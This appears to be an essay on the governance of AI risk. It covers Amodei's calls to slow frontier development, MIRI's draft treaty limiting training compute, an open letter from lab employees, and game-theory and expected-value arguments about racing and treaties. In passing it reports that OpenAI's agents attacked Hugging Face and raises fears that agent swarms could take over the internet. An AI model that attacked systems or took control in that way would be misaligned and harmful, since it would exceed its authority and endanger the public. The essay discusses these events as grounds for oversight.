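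A careful developer needs to influence its rivals, because building a safe system first doesn't end the race. Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that the winner would also have to stop everyone else from building AGI, or they would soon have it too.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also cites Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

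If a careful developer would cut the risk by five percentage points, and each month of lost preparation adds half a point, joining is worthwhile only if it speeds up the arrival of powerful AI by less than ten months. The gaps between laboratories are small, so removing Anthropic tomorrow would probably delay frontier AI development by only a few months. But its success may also have led rivals to invest more and release models sooner, and nobody has measured that effect.

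### Can one company stay careful?

Amodei said in January that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", though he saw a way to slow it slightly. Democracies could deny chips to authoritarian countries and spend the resulting lead on greater caution. By September he was calling for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

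- *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
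- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He now believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the work researchers would do in that time.

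His two reasons are good grounds for wanting a slowdown, but they don't show that one has become feasible. Rival chief executives later supported him, but the two governments that matter most were hostile. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

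Anthropic's own restraint has been modest. The company delayed its next model by at least six weeks, about a ninth of the shorter of the two periods Amodei thinks would make a large difference. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), who cites a Reuters report.

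Anthropic can consistently do less alone than it asks the law to require of everyone. A fisherman who wants a quota on all boats gains little by staying in harbour, because the other boats will catch the fish he leaves. But this is a weaker defence for one of the biggest companies in the field, and Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Its voluntary wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it recommends, which gives some indication of how much competition reduces caution.

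Critics also question Amodei's motives. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A selfish motive wouldn't make the argument for building AI unsound, but it would be a reason to distrust claims that only Anthropic can check. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The promise would be more convincing if he said what evidence would persuade him of that.

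A developer can doubt society's capacity and build AI without contradicting itself. But it would be inconsistent if it justified building by pointing to its rivals' recklessness and then opposed laws that would restrain them. Amodei's stated position avoids this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient, since one careless company could endanger everyone, and that he wants regulators to be able to block dangerous training as well as releases.

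### Asking weak governments for a strong treaty

Amodei has doubts about governments too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, but he still wants these institutions to act.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, asks for much more. Scher and colleagues, on its technical governance team, have drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how many calculations anyone may use to train a model. Using more than 10^24 would be illegal, and using between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the higher limit.

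To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the higher one in about four years, so a small secret cluster would be little use for training a frontier model.

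Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about AI companies' ability to align superintelligence, and they admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. But they think a halt would be technically feasible if governments wanted one. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and governments can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a machine has good intentions. The plan is less convincing where it restricts research, because ideas are harder to track than hardware, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

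They have published the draft treaty before governments want it so that it will be ready if leaders become alarmed. They also warn that delay will make a halt harder to verify, as more people acquire chips and better methods reduce the computing needed. So someone who expects governments to do nothing this year can still have good reason to write a treaty for them.

Suleyman's position in *The Coming Wave* looks more contradictory. At the start of the book he says that containment, the ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology, is not possible, and he argues that societies have hardly ever achieved it for long. Later he says that it must be possible, because uncontained technology could lead to catastrophe, and the measures needed to prevent one could lead to a surveillance state. He then proposes ten steps towards containment, including audits, treaties and using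 bottlenecks such as chip supplies to buy time.

Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because needing something doesn't make it possible. They are compatible if Suleyman means containment fails by default and would take an unprecedented effort. He also thinks critics should help build the technology, and he later became head of Microsoft's consumer AI products.

### The employees' letter

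Many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, both build AI and campaign about its risks. In the letter, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

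They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. Zvi makes the same distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and says that before the Hugging Face attack he would have considered a forced slowdown premature. Someone can want the tools to exist even if they think a slowdown will probably never be needed.

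Some signatories even doubt that the brake would be beneficial. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The companies responded warmly. OpenAI told Gold (2026), for *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that it hoped to contribute to such work under the government's leadership. But supporting the development of a brake requires very little of a company until somebody uses it.

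### What a 5% chance is worth

Suppose a campaigner puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, believes a treaty would reduce it to 10%, and gives the treaty only a 5% chance. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 10% = 24.25%

A small chance of a treaty therefore lowers the expected risk by 0.75 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction is equivalent to saving 60 million lives. A pessimist can rationally work for the treaty even while thinking it will almost certainly fail.

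The campaigner shouldn't take credit for the whole 0.75 points, because the treaty might have had some chance without her. If her movement raises the treaty's chance from 4% to 5%, it lowers the risk by 0.15 points (0.01 × 15), equivalent to 12 million lives. She should also compare this with what else the movement could do. If it could reduce the risk by 0.3 points by using the same people and money for technical safety research, it should probably do that instead.

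Campaigning can also backfire. Suppose it has a 20% chance of leading to a bad agreement, such as one that a rival secretly evades, and that this raises the risk from 25% to 30%. The possibility of a bad agreement then adds one percentage point to the expected risk (0.2 × 5), more than the 0.75 points that the possibility of a good treaty removes. Someone who believes governments are merely slow can therefore support a treaty with only a 5% chance of success, but someone who believes governments are likely to misuse it would need a higher chance of success to support it.

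### The costs of success

A treaty that worked would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million deaths, and thirty years would lead to 180 million. A treaty that cut the risk of extinction from 25% to 10% would save the equivalent of 1.2 billion people, so even a thirty-year delay would be worthwhile. But if the treaty cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would save the equivalent of eight million, and a delay of more than 16 months would cause more deaths than the treaty prevented.

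Bans can also be hard to lift. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban would block the technology's benefits even if researchers solved the safety problem.

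Giving governments the power to stop AI is dangerous in itself. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections under their treaty might leak secrets. They also admit that the treaty could help authoritarian rulers, though they think the present course is worse. The treaty would also put the United States and China in charge of inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt other countries' projects. Amodei warned in January that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control the off switch.

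Le Pogam's objection is serious for pessimists, because someone who thinks officials don't understand AI can't assume they will understand it once they can license it. The best reply is to propose tasks that officials can do and outsiders can check. Chip limits meet those conditions better than more sophisticated proposals do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours one of the more sophisticated kind, a cap on the total risk a company may impose, such as a 1% existential risk per month. The group admits that this may be hard to carry out competently. Even perfect compliance would allow a risk of about 11% a year (1 − 0.99^12), and auditors who underestimated the risk by half would allow more than 21%.

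### Can pessimism make itself true?

Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and "self-fulfilling". People who are sure that nothing will work have no reason to try, and agreements depend on each side expecting the other to keep its word.

Grace's game of an arms race shows how this can happen. With a 50% chance that building AI destroys everyone, each player does best to copy the other, so the choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is h, a player's expected results are

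- hold back: −10(1 − h)
- build: −1 × h − 6(1 − h)

Holding back is the better choice only if the other player is more than 80% likely to hold back too. Two players who each think the other is 70% likely to hold back will therefore both build, even though both would prefer that neither did. If each could raise the other's confidence to 90%, both would hold back. The belief that "others will build it anyway" can become true in the same way, because every company that acts on it gives its rivals more evidence that it is true.

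Public statements may help break this circle. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter partly to help create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A researcher who has privately worried about the race can now see that more than a thousand colleagues, including senior people at rival companies, worry too. The letter is much weaker evidence of what those companies would do if slowing down became expensive.

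Optimism can do as much damage as pessimism because, as Schubert warned, optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves. A government confident that companies will make AI safe has little reason to pay for inspectors.

MIRI has drafted a treaty despite its pessimism, and Amodei meant his January essay to jolt people awake. But pessimists who despaired and moved on to other work don't write treaties or essays, so these examples are poor evidence of how often pessimism discourages people.

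A pessimist shouldn't pretend to be hopeful just because hope is useful. If she thinks a treaty has a 5% chance, she can say so, and add that she would raise her estimate to 15% if the United States and China began inspecting each other's data centres. Her audience would then know how bad she thinks the odds are and what she thinks would improve them.
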